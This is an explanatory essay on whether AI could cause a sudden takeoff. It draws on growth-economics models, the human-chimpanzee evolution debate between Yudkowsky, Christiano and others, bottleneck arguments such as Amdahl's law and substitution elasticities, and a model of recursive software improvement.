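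The number of possible combinations does change. Ten goods can make 210 different groups of four, while a hundred goods can make about 3.9 million. So the number of goods rises very slowly for thousands of years and then shoots up. Rulers who seize inventions or kill inventors lower the chance of success and delay the takeoff, but the takeoff still happens eventually as long as some chance remains.

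The model shows that a break can appear in the record without anything new happening at the time. It is weaker as an explanation of the actual takeoff, because Koppl and colleagues chose the chance of success to make output match estimates since AD 1, so they fitted the takeoff's date rather than predicting it. They also took population from the historical record. Once groups of four dominate, new goods appear in proportion to the fourth power of the number that already exist, which is the accelerating equation with b = 3. That feedback is much stronger than Kremer or Roodman found, and nothing in the process would make growth slow down again.

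### The slowdown since the 1960s

In 1960 the scientist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population data. They announced, partly as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The actual population on that day was about 8.3 billion. Population growth had peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had since fallen by more than half. Growth in world output also fell, from above 5% a year in the 1960s to about 3% in recent decades.

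Fewer births explain a large part of this. The growth rate of output is roughly the growth rate of population plus that of output per person, so slower population growth directly accounts for about one of the two percentage points. It may have had a larger effect by weakening the feedback loop. In Kremer's basic model, better technology leads to more people, who then have more ideas. Once people became rich enough, they began having smaller families, and extra output stopped producing extra inventors. Kremer's fuller model allows for this, and a positive b estimated from the centuries before 1960 may no longer apply.

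Ideas may also have become harder to find. Roodman calculated from American data for 1930–2015 that each 1% improvement in technology made the next 1% about 3% more expensive. Growth would still explode in his model unless that figure were about 9%, because a richer world can afford much more research. But the model assumes that population and every other important input keep growing with output. If population doesn't respond to output, steady growth becomes possible.

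The remaining explanation is that the slowdown is a pause. Growth has paused for longer before. In Kremer's table, world population was 190 million in AD 200 and only 200 million in 600. The recent slowdown has lasted only sixty years, but even at 3% a year, output doubles about two and a half times in that period, whereas it hardly grew in those four centuries. If accelerations tend to come once every few doublings, as Christiano suggests, the recent slowdown is stronger evidence against the trend than its length in years implies.

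American output per person is also hard to reconcile with steady acceleration. It has grown by an average of about 1.7% a year since 1820, and the long-run rate changed little with the arrival of electrification, cars and computers. Roodman concedes that this is a puzzle for his model, but he thinks it is one for economists too. Standard models produce steady growth mainly by assuming that technology or population grows at a fixed rate.

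AI might restore the link between wealth and the amount of research. If computers can do the work of researchers, a richer world can do more research by buying more computers, without needing more people. Standard growth models usually predict explosive growth when machines can replace labour that well.

World growth figures show no sign of an AI-driven acceleration so far. In October 2025 the International Monetary Fund forecast growth of 3.2% for 2025 and 3.1% for 2026, which would be ordinary for the past fifty years. Any effect of AI falls within the usual variation. A small rise would not prove much either, since building data centres adds to output even if the AI they run never makes anyone more productive.

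The absence of a surge doesn't prove much either. Christiano imagined an automated part of the economy that doubles every one or two years. When it made up 10% of the total, it would add at least five percentage points to annual growth, and ten after one more doubling. Three to seven years earlier, when it made up only 1%, it would add about half a point, which is easy to miss. Christiano still thought such a takeoff would probably be gradual by the doubling test, meaning that world output would double over four years before it first doubled in one.

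## Was the arrival of humans a sudden jump in ability?

Some people who expect an abrupt intelligence explosion look for a precedent in human evolution, long before farming. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated about seven million years ago, which is recent by evolutionary standards, and the two species still have similar brains. Yet humans can build nuclear reactors, which are far more advanced than the stones chimpanzees use to crack nuts.

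Whether the gap between humans and other animals opened suddenly depends on what is measured. Brains grew gradually over millions of years, but most of the difference in technology appeared within the last ten thousand years.

### The threshold argument

In a 2008 passage quoted in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that the gap between humans and chimpanzees "lightly suggests" a critical threshold in general intelligence. He compared crossing this threshold to adding the last gear to a machine, which makes the machine far more powerful.

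Yudkowsky gave a fuller version of this argument in a 2021 exchange with Christiano. Natural selection made early humans good at chipping flint handaxes, making water pouches and outwitting each other. The same brains turned out to be good enough for nuclear physics and metallurgy, which none of their ancestors had practised. Since natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, Yudkowsky inferred that small changes to a chimpanzee-like brain can improve it at a huge range of tasks at once. AI researchers might come across a similar change.

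The argument does not require a sudden change in the brain. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, from the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, grants that our ancestors' brains got bigger and better in small steps. It compares intelligence to a nuclear chain reaction, in which neutrons split atoms and release more neutrons. A tiny change in the material determines whether the reaction dies out or grows. If each neutron leads to 0.99 new ones on average, the reaction dies out, but at 1.01 there are about 21,000 times as many neutrons after a thousand rounds.

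Yudkowsky also argued that evolution showed no sign of diminishing returns to intelligence. On the usual dates, it took roughly two million years to get from *Australopithecus*, an upright ape with a small brain, to *Homo erectus*, and slightly less to get from there to *Homo sapiens*. If each improvement had been ten times as hard as the last, the second step should have taken far longer. Yudkowsky called this comparison very oversimplified, but he also argued from the brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the human body's total. If extra thinking had stopped being worth the energy, a more efficient brain design should have led to smaller brains that did the same work on less food, but brains kept growing.

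### Brains and tools changed gradually

These are the usual rough estimates of brain size:

| Group | When it lived | Typical brain volume |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees | Today | 400 cm³ |
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9–2.9 million years ago | 450 cm³ |
| *Homo habilis* | 2.4–1.5 million years ago | 600–650 cm³ |
| Early *Homo erectus* | 1.9–1.5 million years ago | 850 cm³ |
| Late *Homo erectus* | Less than a million years ago | 1,000 cm³ |
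| Neanderthals | 400,000–40,000 years ago | 1,450 cm³ |
| *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 years ago to today | 1,350 cm³ |

Brain volume tripled in about three million years. At 25 years per generation, that is an average increase of about a thousandth of one per cent per generation. Thomas Püschel and colleagues (2024) analysed fossils from the whole period and found that brains mostly grew gradually within each species, rather than jumping in size from one species to the next. The fossils are too sparse to rule out short bursts of faster growth.

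Brain size can only partly explain human ability, since elephants have much bigger brains than people. In a discussion with Yudkowsky, the researcher Carl Shulman pointed out that 98% of an elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, apparently to control its trunk. The human cerebral cortex has three times as many neurons as an elephant's. Primates also fit more neurons into a brain of a given size. Having ten times as many neurons would make a rodent brain about 40 times as heavy, but a primate brain only about 13 times as heavy. Chimpanzees share this advantage, so it can't by itself explain why humans pulled ahead of them.

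The oldest known stone tools are about 3.3 million years old. Handaxes appeared about 1.75 million years ago, and people kept making them for more than a million years. Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault (2024) counted the steps needed to make stone tools from different periods. Before about 600,000 years ago, the most complex sequences had around seven steps, which is close to what people or apes can manage without building on earlier generations' techniques. After that, some sequences had as many as 18 steps.

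*Evolution of human intelligence* dates modern human behaviour to 50,000 years ago at the latest. Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks argued in *The Revolution That Wasn't* (2000) that its elements, such as pigments, bone tools and long-distance trade, appeared in Africa at different times over more than 200,000 years, rather than in the sudden revolution archaeologists had once described.

So the record shows faster progress in toolmaking, but no clear jump in level. Modern brains did not quickly make people powerful either, since about 97% of our species' history had passed before anyone farmed. A metric such as distance travelled into space gives a bigger discontinuity, but AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) sets such cases aside. Any metric that starts at zero makes an infinite jump at its first nonzero value.

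### Christiano's reply

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018), the best-known reply to the threshold argument, argues that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for making technology, doing science or accumulating culture. A chimpanzee's survival depends mostly on other skills, so simple changes that would have made it much better at these three things could fail to evolve for millions of years. Evolution also cannot plan ahead, and although shared knowledge is extremely useful to a group over many generations, an individual gains little by passing it on.

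Once conditions changed and these abilities became advantageous, they could improve very quickly. Christiano expected AI to be different because developers want useful systems from the start. If a simple change makes a system much more useful, they have a reason to adopt it as soon as they find it.

If this is right, someone who had bred animals for human-like success could have produced a weaker version of humans much earlier. AI Impacts suggests that this animal might have had a chimpanzee-sized brain and been somewhat less capable than a human. AI Impacts also found that single features jump more often than overall performance, which gives some support to Christiano's argument, since overall performance is usually closer to what people are trying to improve.

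Yudkowsky called this an argument from ignorance. The fact that evolution selected for different things than AI researchers do does not show that AI will improve smoothly. The small changes that made humans so capable exist whether or not evolution was selecting for them, and AI researchers could find a comparable change before weaker systems had much time to affect the economy.

Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagree about what intelligence is. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, summarised the difference in the discussion between Shulman and Yudkowsky. According to Shah, Yudkowsky thinks humans get their influence over the world from an underlying ability that chimpanzees lack entirely, while Christiano thinks there are only increasingly general rules of thumb, which bring increasing influence. Brain measurements cannot settle this, because both views allow brains to grow gradually.

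Christiano's reply gives a good reason not to treat the human–chimpanzee gap as a forecast for AI, but it does not show that AI progress will be smooth, because that depends on what developers do.

### Will developers find every simple, powerful change?

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, examined this assumption in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He gave a 50% chance that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and only a 30% chance that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AI systems.

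Ngo's doubt about chimpanzees was that culture may not be much use to an animal until its other abilities are good enough. One reason is that skills die out when learners copy them badly. If each learner has a chance p of copying a skill correctly and then teaches one other, the average number of people in the chain who ever have the skill is

1 ÷ (1 − p)

That is 10 people when p is 90%, 20 when it is 95% and 100 when it is 99%. A modest improvement in memory or attention could therefore make culture much more valuable, even if evolution had been selecting for culture all along. The effect would be less abrupt in practice, because some skills are easier to copy and would start to accumulate earlier.

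Developers have overlooked important ideas before. Many AI researchers dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons* in 1969. A delay like that can make the eventual jump bigger, because computers keep improving in the meantime. Similarly, planes kept getting faster before they had the range to cross the Atlantic.

Ngo also pointed out that developers shape a neural network's abilities only indirectly, by choosing the data and tests for an automatic training process. If the tests reward something slightly different from what developers want, training could fail to develop a valuable ability, much as evolution did.

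On the other side, Ngo noted that people can make up for what an AI system lacks, so the system can be useful long before it can do a whole job, whereas a wild animal has to do everything for itself. He ended up only slightly more inclined to expect a very fast takeoff.

Today many well-funded companies are looking for improvements, so a long period of neglect seems less likely than it was in 1969. But these companies mostly work on similar systems and could all miss the same thing.

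### The cultural explanation

Another explanation is cultural. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) argue in *What Makes Us Smart?* that people owe their achievements mainly to sharing information across communities and generations. Our ancestors' brains gained about 56 billion neurons over two million years, and on this account the extra neurons were for learning from other people and teaching them. Better learners could preserve more knowledge, which in turn made being a good learner more valuable.

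This complicates Christiano's reply, because it means evolution was selecting for cultural learning during most of the growth in brain size. But the growth was gradual, which is what Christiano would expect of a trait under steady selection.

Accumulated knowledge can change enormously while brains stay almost the same. Groups whose ancestors lived apart for around 50,000 years can learn the same languages and sciences, so this ability is presumably at least that old. A baby from 20,000 years ago could probably become an engineer if brought up today, even though nobody alive then could write, farm or smelt metal.

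In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Vinding (2020) describes symbolic language and technology that each generation improves as advances that began from nothing. People can extend these advances but cannot start them from nothing again. Vinding places the great leap in ability between early humans and people today, and attributes it to thousands of years of cultural change. He therefore thinks it is a mistake to expect a comparable effect from improving one machine's "brain" alone.

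Kremer's comparison of isolated societies fits the cultural explanation, since technology advanced faster in regions with more people. Henrich and Muthukrishna cite similar evidence from American patents between 1880 and 1940. More populous counties produced more patents per person, and people with the same surname patented more in counties with a greater variety of surnames. Inventive people may also have chosen to move to such places, although the researchers tried to allow for this by using chance influences on where immigrants settled, such as railway routes.

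But culture can't be the whole explanation, because brains had to change before anyone could learn everything in human culture. In the late 1940s the psychologists Keith and Catherine Hayes brought up a chimpanzee called Viki in their home, and after years of training she could say only about four words. A chimpanzee's vocal tract makes speech hard, but apes that learned signs also fell far short of human language.

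People who share a culture also differ greatly in what they achieve. Yudkowsky gives the example of the mathematician John von Neumann, who did far more important scientific work than most people of his time, though his brain was not even twice the normal size. Researchers still disagree about what set our species apart, and according to Cantlon (2024), those who look for a general mental ability behind it have not agreed on one.

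Culture may have had a threshold of its own. *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough* suggests that ideas began to evolve in their own right once they spread faster than they died out. Crossing such a threshold need not look sudden. If each person who knew a technique passed it on to an average of 1.01 others, the number who knew it would double only every 70 generations, or about 1,700 years.

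### What culture would predict for AI

Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they begin with language, science and technology that took people many thousands of years to accumulate. This counts against a repeat of the human leap, because AI has already had much of the benefit of joining a culture.

On the other hand, AI systems could share knowledge far better than people do. Teaching someone a skill can take years, and the student may learn it badly. A developer can copy a trained model exactly and train the next model on what thousands of copies have learned. Yudkowsky suggested that humans might be only 1% of the way past the communication threshold, with most of the possible gains still ahead.

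He also gave the opposing argument that the first 1% might have brought most of the benefit, since even a little accumulated knowledge is far better than none. If so, however, it is hard to explain why printing seems to have done so much for societies that could already speak and write.

If the cultural explanation is right, a group of AI systems could make very fast progress without any of them being much cleverer than a person. Their progress would depend partly on how many copies there were and how well they shared results. But Henrich and Muthukrishna also found that groups innovate more when their members think differently from one another, and that too much contact can make everyone settle on a worse solution too early. A million copies of one model might therefore discover much less than a million different researchers.

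### Which parts of the analogy hold

Human evolution is good evidence that modest changes to an existing design can make a mind much more broadly capable, and that steady changes in brains can have very uneven effects on the world. Neither point depends on how people develop AI.

A sudden jump in AI requires an extra assumption, either that developers leave some simple, powerful change unmade for a long time or that systems just short of the threshold are nearly useless. The second looks less likely than it did in 2021, when Yudkowsky said that an AI at a chimpanzee's level would not be very valuable. Language models have since become useful to many people while lacking abilities that almost every adult has. They could still be close to a threshold in some narrower ability, such as running a long research project without help.

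The fossil record also gives little evidence of how long a takeoff would last. Evolution worked through human generations of about 25 years, whereas an AI developer can test a small change in hours and train a large model in months. A step that took evolution a million years might take a company a week or several decades, depending on how hard it is to find and how long each attempt takes.

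## Does dependence on humans rule out a sudden takeoff?

People have taken part in developing every technology so far, so history contains no example of research that carries on without them. Replacing them with machines might speed up progress enormously if people have been holding it back, but it would change much less if they are only one limit among many.

### Machines already build machines

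Vinding sees machines building machines as nothing new and doubts that human programmers are the main limit on progress. Even if a million times as many agents suddenly started writing better software, the supply of hardware and energy would soon hold them back. Improving those takes the whole economy, so Vinding thinks that asking whether intelligence can explode amounts to asking whether the economy can.

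Tim Tyler uses programming to make a similar case in *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*. Tyler began by writing machine code for a computer with 32 kilobytes of memory, and spent much of the time making programs fit. Software now does most of that drudgery, and also tidies up code and finds errors in it. Tyler argues that networks of people and machines design new machines, and that these networks are improving. Tyler therefore calls it a fallacy to say, as some people do, that an intelligence explosion can't have started because individual humans design the machines and are not getting any cleverer.

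The history of computing is the best evidence for this view. Computers do arithmetic about 100 billion times as fast as they did in the Second World War, according to Aghion, Jones and Jones in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. The economist Charles Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), notes that an ordinary desk now holds roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s. The American economy kept growing at about 2% a year, even though machines have been superhuman at some kinds of thinking for decades.

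But a continuous process can still change pace dramatically. Tyler quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated that the largest nervous systems doubled in size every fifteen million years, while the processing power of robot controllers doubles every year or two. If these are stages of one long explosion, as Tyler believes, that explosion became about ten million times faster when it moved from brains to computers. Tyler also counts any exponential growth from a chain reaction as an explosion, a weaker standard than the usual one, which requires the growth rate itself to rise.

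### Vinding's two models

Vinding traces much of the disagreement to the use of "intelligence" to mean both an individual's mental ability and the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Achieving goals such as putting up a large building or sending a spacecraft to the Moon also takes tools, materials and other people. Vinding then describes two simple models, meant as opposite ends of a spectrum.

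| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the ability to achieve goals comes from individual minds? | Most of it | A fairly modest part |
| What limits technological progress? | Mainly human mental ability | Many things, including human mental ability |
| How quickly will machines overtake the human abilities that matter most for growth? | Perhaps within weeks or months | Over decades or even centuries |
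| What happens to economic growth? | The economy starts doubling every few months or weeks | Growth roughly follows existing trends |

Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Good hold views close to Model 1, while Naam, Tyler and Chollet hold views close to Model 2. Vinding favours Model 2, and thinks there is less than a 20% chance that self-improving AI will make the economy double in under a year.

Vinding mainly tests Model 1 against what has happened as computers overtook people at more and more tasks. The simplest version of the model implies that growth should have been rising, but world economic growth has fallen since the 1960s. Hardware progress has slowed too. By the early 2020s, the fastest supercomputer was about a tenth as fast as it would have been had the trend from 1993 to 2013 continued.

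This test doesn't rule out another version of Model 1, in which growth takes off only when machines overtake people at particular abilities, such as planning and running research. Vinding takes this possibility seriously but asks why those abilities should matter so much more than the ones computers already have. One possible answer is that they may be bottlenecks on growth.

### Why the last few per cent matter most

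Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI learns to do 80 days' worth of the work 100 times as fast. Those 80 days shrink to 0.8. The other 20 days still go at human speed, so the project takes 20.8 days, and research as a whole is only 4.8 times as fast. The general rule, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law, is

speed-up = 1 ÷ (h + (1 − h) ÷ m)

Here h is the share of the work that stays at human speed, and m is how many times faster the machines do the rest. In the example, the overall speedup is 1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.008) = 4.8.

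| Share of the work automated | Machines 100 times as fast | Machines 1,000 times as fast | Machines infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 95% | 17 | 20 | 20 |
| 99% | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 100% | 100 | 1,000 | No limit |

Making the machines ten times faster barely speeds up research that is 80% automated, because the human work takes up nearly all of the time, but it makes fully automated research ten times faster. Automating the last 1% of the work doubles the speed of research if the machines are 100 times as fast as people, and multiplies it by eleven if they are 1,000 times as fast.

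This is why superhuman arithmetic could have had such a modest effect. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, gives the example of a scientific project in which reading the literature and thinking of hypotheses take 5% of the time. Doing both 100 times as fast would shorten the project by less than 5%. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, similarly points out that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

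Both of Vinding's models fit the history of computing. If people are the main bottleneck, faster calculation should have little effect while people still do everything else. The absence of an intelligence explosion so far is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if machines did all the work.

Nobody knows how small the human share of the work could get. According to *AI’s most important number has never been measured*, every published estimate comes from studies of how people currently spend their time, and none measures how much work requires a person. For example, a scientist may spend a fifth of the week in meetings that an automated laboratory wouldn't need.

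### When fast work can replace slow work

Amdahl's law assumes that extra fast work can never make up for missing slow work, but in real research it sometimes can. Suppose a laboratory can run only ten experiments a month, but AI gets so good at choosing them that researchers learn as much from five as they used to from ten. Research then goes twice as fast, although no experiment takes less time. *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction* accepts that better choices can partly compensate for slow experiments, but maintains that the slowest step can still limit the whole process.

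Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is zero, two inputs are like left and right shoes, and more of one is useless without more of the other. When σ is between zero and one, adding more of one input raises output, but only up to a ceiling set by the scarce input. When σ is one, there is no ceiling, but production still requires some of each input. When σ is above one, production can continue without one of the inputs entirely.

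Aghion and colleagues built a model in which research consists of many equally important tasks. Machines do some of them, and a fixed number of researchers concentrate on the rest. If σ is below one and the supply of machine work is unlimited, their equations imply that

largest possible speed-up = (1 ÷ h)^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))

where h is again the share of tasks left to people. When σ is zero, this gives the same ceiling as Amdahl's law. Even a little flexibility raises it a lot.

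| Share of tasks automated | σ = 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 | 10 | 25 | No limit |
| 95% | 20 | 72 | 400 | No limit |
| 99% | 100 | 720 | 10,000 | No limit |

These are ceilings, and research would approach them only if machine work became extremely plentiful.

The value of σ also determines whether partial automation could cause an explosion. If σ is below one and automation stops short of 100%, research gets a one-off boost, but the economy's long-run growth rate usually stays the same. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, the limit imposed by those tasks keeps rising, and growth can be permanently faster without exploding. In the examples Aghion and colleagues give, an explosion with σ below one requires machines to do every task.

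If σ is exactly one, automating enough tasks is sufficient to make growth explode. In one example, this happens with only half the tasks in production and half in research automated, as long as new ideas raise output strongly enough. If σ is above one, accumulating more machines could cause an explosion without any further automation. This is one reason Aghion and colleagues think a value below one is more natural.

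Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use a σ of 0.3 for the whole economy. They calculate that if machines became infinitely productive at half of the work people are paid for, which makes up about a third of the economy, total output would rise by less than 20%. This illustrates how much the remaining tasks can limit output, although the calculation leaves out any gain from moving displaced workers into other jobs.

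### The past contains no case without people

The main reply to Vinding and Tyler is that every case in the historical record involved people. If people were the bottleneck, the record can't show how fast technology could advance without them.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) apply this reply to AI. They agree that earlier technologies had feedback loops, as in Naam's example of Intel, but argue that AI may differ in the share of the work it does to produce its successor. As that share grows, each improvement in software speeds up more of the research that leads to the next one.

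People have probably been an unusually slow part of the research feedback loop, since each new researcher takes decades to train. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at a running cost similar to today's, a single leading company's computers could do the work of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ now. They expect that even at the current pace of efficiency gains, an automated workforce could grow 100-fold in months or years. The number of American researchers took seven decades to grow that much.

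The history of automation gives this reply some indirect support. Jones and Tonetti estimate that 87% of American productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared if machines had kept improving but taken over no new tasks. Most of the growth came from moving work from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. The figure is uncertain because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to judge which tasks industries had automated and when. The estimate also falls to 57% under another assumption about σ.

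Arithmetic is probably the closest example of a job that people have handed over entirely to machines. Once electronic computers took over, human brains no longer limited its speed, which rose by a factor of 100 billion, according to Aghion and colleagues. But arithmetic was only one step in research that people still directed, so the example cannot show how fast a whole field would advance without them.

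The missing precedent weakens the historical argument against an explosion but provides no evidence for one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that Good's explosion might not follow even if AI automates all of its own research, because ideas may get harder to find or some other input may run short.

Two common sceptical claims are also in tension. Narayanan thinks research will keep needing people, while Vinding thinks people are only one of many things that limit it. If people are a severe bottleneck, replacing them would greatly speed up progress, and if they are a minor one, technology's past dependence on them is little evidence of how fast it could go. A sceptic can consistently hold that people are essential and machines will never replace them, or that machines could replace them without making much difference, but people's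 involvement so far doesn't establish either view.

### Experiments, chips, energy and regulation

Sceptics can answer that humans are not the only bottleneck. In commercial aviation, for example, Duraisamy (2025) points out in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* that even a perfect AI designer would have to wait for prototypes, thousands of hours of physical tests, regulators, factories and new supply chains. If AI can remove 30% of the delay, aviation advances only about 1.4 times as fast. People account for some of the remaining 70%, but replacing them would not make metal fatigue tests much shorter.

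Physical limits can matter even more than delays. Aghion and colleagues contrast computers with power plants, whose efficiency has improved only modestly and cannot exceed thermodynamic limits. In their model, growth comes to depend on whatever is essential and hard to improve, so even a superintelligence might do little for the economy if energy is one of those things.

This problem affects AI research less than aviation, because most AI research happens on computers and improving software does not require new factories. A takeoff in AI software could therefore happen without an economic explosion, at least at first. So answering Vinding's question about the whole economy would not settle whether AI itself could advance suddenly.

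AI research still has slow steps of its own. Chan and colleagues say that training a leading model can take three months or more. Suppose a company now takes a year to produce each new generation, including three months of training. If AI did everything else instantly, the company could produce four generations a year. That would be fast, but far slower than a new generation every day. The company might get around the limit by improving a model after its main training run, or by training the next one with less computation. Nobody knows how much either method could help.

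Experiments also compete for a limited number of chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated how easily research labour can substitute for computing power in AI companies, a quantity called the elasticity of substitution (σ), and got opposite answers from two models. In the baseline model they are strong substitutes, so a large supply of AI researchers could speed up progress without many more chips. The other model accounts for the growing amount of computing power needed for experiments at the scale of the largest systems. Its estimate of σ is about zero, which means that extra researchers would mostly wait for chips. The data are too limited to choose between the two models.

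Millions of AI researchers might also be hard to coordinate. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that a project can use only as much research effort as it can divide up, coordinate and put back together. In the past, projects usually ran short of researchers before they reached that limit, but they could reach it if AI makes researchers plentiful. But AI might also improve coordination, as software for managing teams of AI agents already does.

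Finally, people may stay involved in research because they choose to. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish research that AI could do alone from research that it does alone, since regulation or slow adoption can keep people involved long after they stop being necessary. They also expect that shortages of electricity and investment could slow the growth of computing power. These limits could slow a takeoff or end it early, but they come from chips, electricity and politics, and the fact that past inventions needed humans is not evidence for any of them.

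### Gradual automation gives a warning, but the end can be abrupt

Companies are gradually automating AI research, which should make a takeoff less surprising. Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter about AI, described this pattern when GPT-4 was current. Researchers delegate a few tasks to a model, which helps them build a better model, and they delegate more tasks to that one. Research could therefore become much faster well before AI can do all of it. By the earlier arithmetic, it would be almost five times as fast once 80% of it was automated. Outsiders might still miss the early signs, because companies use their newest models internally first.

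But research can speed up abruptly even if machines take it over at a steady rate. Suppose machines are 100 times as fast as people and take over one more percentage point of the research each month, starting from 80%. In the first fifteen months, research goes from 4.8 to 17 times its original speed. In the next four it reaches 50 times, and in the final month it doubles to 100. If the machines are 1,000 times as fast, the final month takes it from 91 to 1,000, even though automation increases by the same one percentage point as in every other month.

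A long delay before the last human step disappears could make the takeoff even more abrupt, just as the long wait for planes that could cross the Atlantic made the jump in the crossing speed record larger. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, finds a related discontinuity in a model of people working with AI. As long as some fixed share of the decisions in a project is new to the AI, the human effort required grows in proportion to the project's size. If that share falls to zero, the effort no longer depends on the project's size, and the model has no gradual transition between the two cases.

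The argument that dependence on humans rules out a sudden takeoff assumes that the human share of research won't shrink along the way. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates improvements that make AI more efficient at research from improvements that shrink the set of tasks only people can do. Efficiency gains alone are eventually limited by how fast people can do their tasks, while capability gains keep easing that limit. If capability improves quickly enough, research could accelerate a great deal while some tasks still need people.

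The end would also be less abrupt if code reviews gradually became rarer, as Tyler expects. If a machine takes one hour to make each change to a program, and each human review adds a 24-hour delay, reviewing every change means 25 hours per change. Reviewing every tenth change cuts the average to 3.4 hours, and reviewing every hundredth cuts it to 1.24. Dropping reviews altogether then saves only about another quarter of an hour per change.

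In that case Tyler is right that removing people completely makes little difference. Most of the speed-up comes earlier, when the company goes from reviewing every change to reviewing every tenth, a decision it could make in an afternoon. Whether the change is gradual depends on how quickly people come to trust the machines, and competition could push a company to trust them too soon.

Economist-style models of this handover allow for a wide range of speeds. In an older forecast, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Tom Davidson estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20% of the world's mental work to being able to do all of it. Assuming this happens by 2100, he gave about a 25% chance that it takes less than a year, 50% less than three years, and 80% less than ten. So expecting gradual automation is compatible with expecting a very fast takeoff.

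Growth accelerates much more slowly in Jones and Tonetti's simulations. If machines improve at the pace they have in American business generally, growth reaches only about 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and output becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

In the slower simulation, Jones and Tonetti compared a future in which machines eventually do every task with one in which people always keep about 3% of them. The two futures are indistinguishable for the first 75 years. Growth later explodes in the fully automated future and eventually falls to a low rate in the other.

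## Can self-improvement run away without a single jump?

A takeoff does not need a jump, because progress along a smooth curve can still transform the world within a few years if each improvement brings the next one sooner. In AI research, better AI can speed up progress by doing more research, but the remaining improvements get harder to find.

### Continuous does not mean slow

By Christiano's doubling test, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. In a fast takeoff, no four-year doubling comes first, so growth might go from 3% a year to 3,000% without a period of 30% growth in between.

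A slow takeoff in this sense could still be extremely fast by ordinary standards. At today's growth rate of about 3% a year, the world economy doubles in about 23 years. Suppose instead that it doubles in four years, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The next three doublings take two years, one year and six months. Three years after the four-year doubling ends, the economy has quadrupled, and at four years the formula gives an infinite economy.

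On a curve like this, a takeoff counts as fast only if each doubling takes less than a quarter as long as the last. Christiano expected a slow takeoff because somewhat weaker AI would already be speeding up the economy before the most powerful AI arrived. Large economic effects would therefore begin earlier than in a fast takeoff that ended on the same date.

### A model of research that feeds on itself

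Most recent models of an intelligence explosion adapt one that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In the AI version, A is software efficiency, or how much a developer can do with a given amount of computing power. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many copies of an equally good AI researcher. The model is

(dA/dt)/A = c R^λ A^(−β)

The left side is the growth rate of A. On the right, R is research effort and c is a constant.

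The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. λ is usually lower because researchers duplicate each other's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling their number makes progress about 52% faster.

The exponent β measures how quickly the work gets harder. If β is 0.5, each time efficiency doubles, the growth rate that the same researchers can achieve falls by about 29%.

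While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. But if AI does all of it on a fixed number of chips, doubling A also doubles the number of AI researchers. R is then proportional to A, and the growth rate varies as

A^(λ−β)

Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, that is, if r = λ/β is above 1. When efficiency and research effort are both growing steadily, r is also the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of effort, so researchers can try to estimate r from past data.

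With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is 1.2. Each time efficiency doubles, the extra researchers speed up growth by 52% and harder problems slow it by 29%. Growth is then about 7% faster overall, so the next doubling takes about 93% as long. If β is 0.86 instead, r is 0.7, and each doubling takes about 20% longer than the last because the slowdown from harder problems outweighs the speedup from extra researchers.

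The table shows how much this matters if λ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes six months.

| Rise in software efficiency | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thousandfold | 3.7 years | 5 years | 13 years |
| A millionfold | 5.6 years | 10 years | 91 years |
| A trillionfold | 7.0 years | 20 years | 3,400 years |
| Infinite | 7.5 years | Never | Never |

With r at 1.2, the curve has no jumps or bends. Yet the first thousandfold gain in efficiency takes almost four years, and the last one before the total reaches a trillionfold takes less than six months. By then efficiency is doubling every 12 days.

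At first, this explosion would look much like a process that was fading out. The first three doublings take about 17 months if r is 1.2 and about 22 months if it is 0.7. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes a similar point with a "reproduction number", which is above one when improvements build on each other from one development cycle to the next. The number could rise above one before anyone noticed AI research accelerating. Research could also be very fast without the number exceeding one, simply because the researchers are productive.

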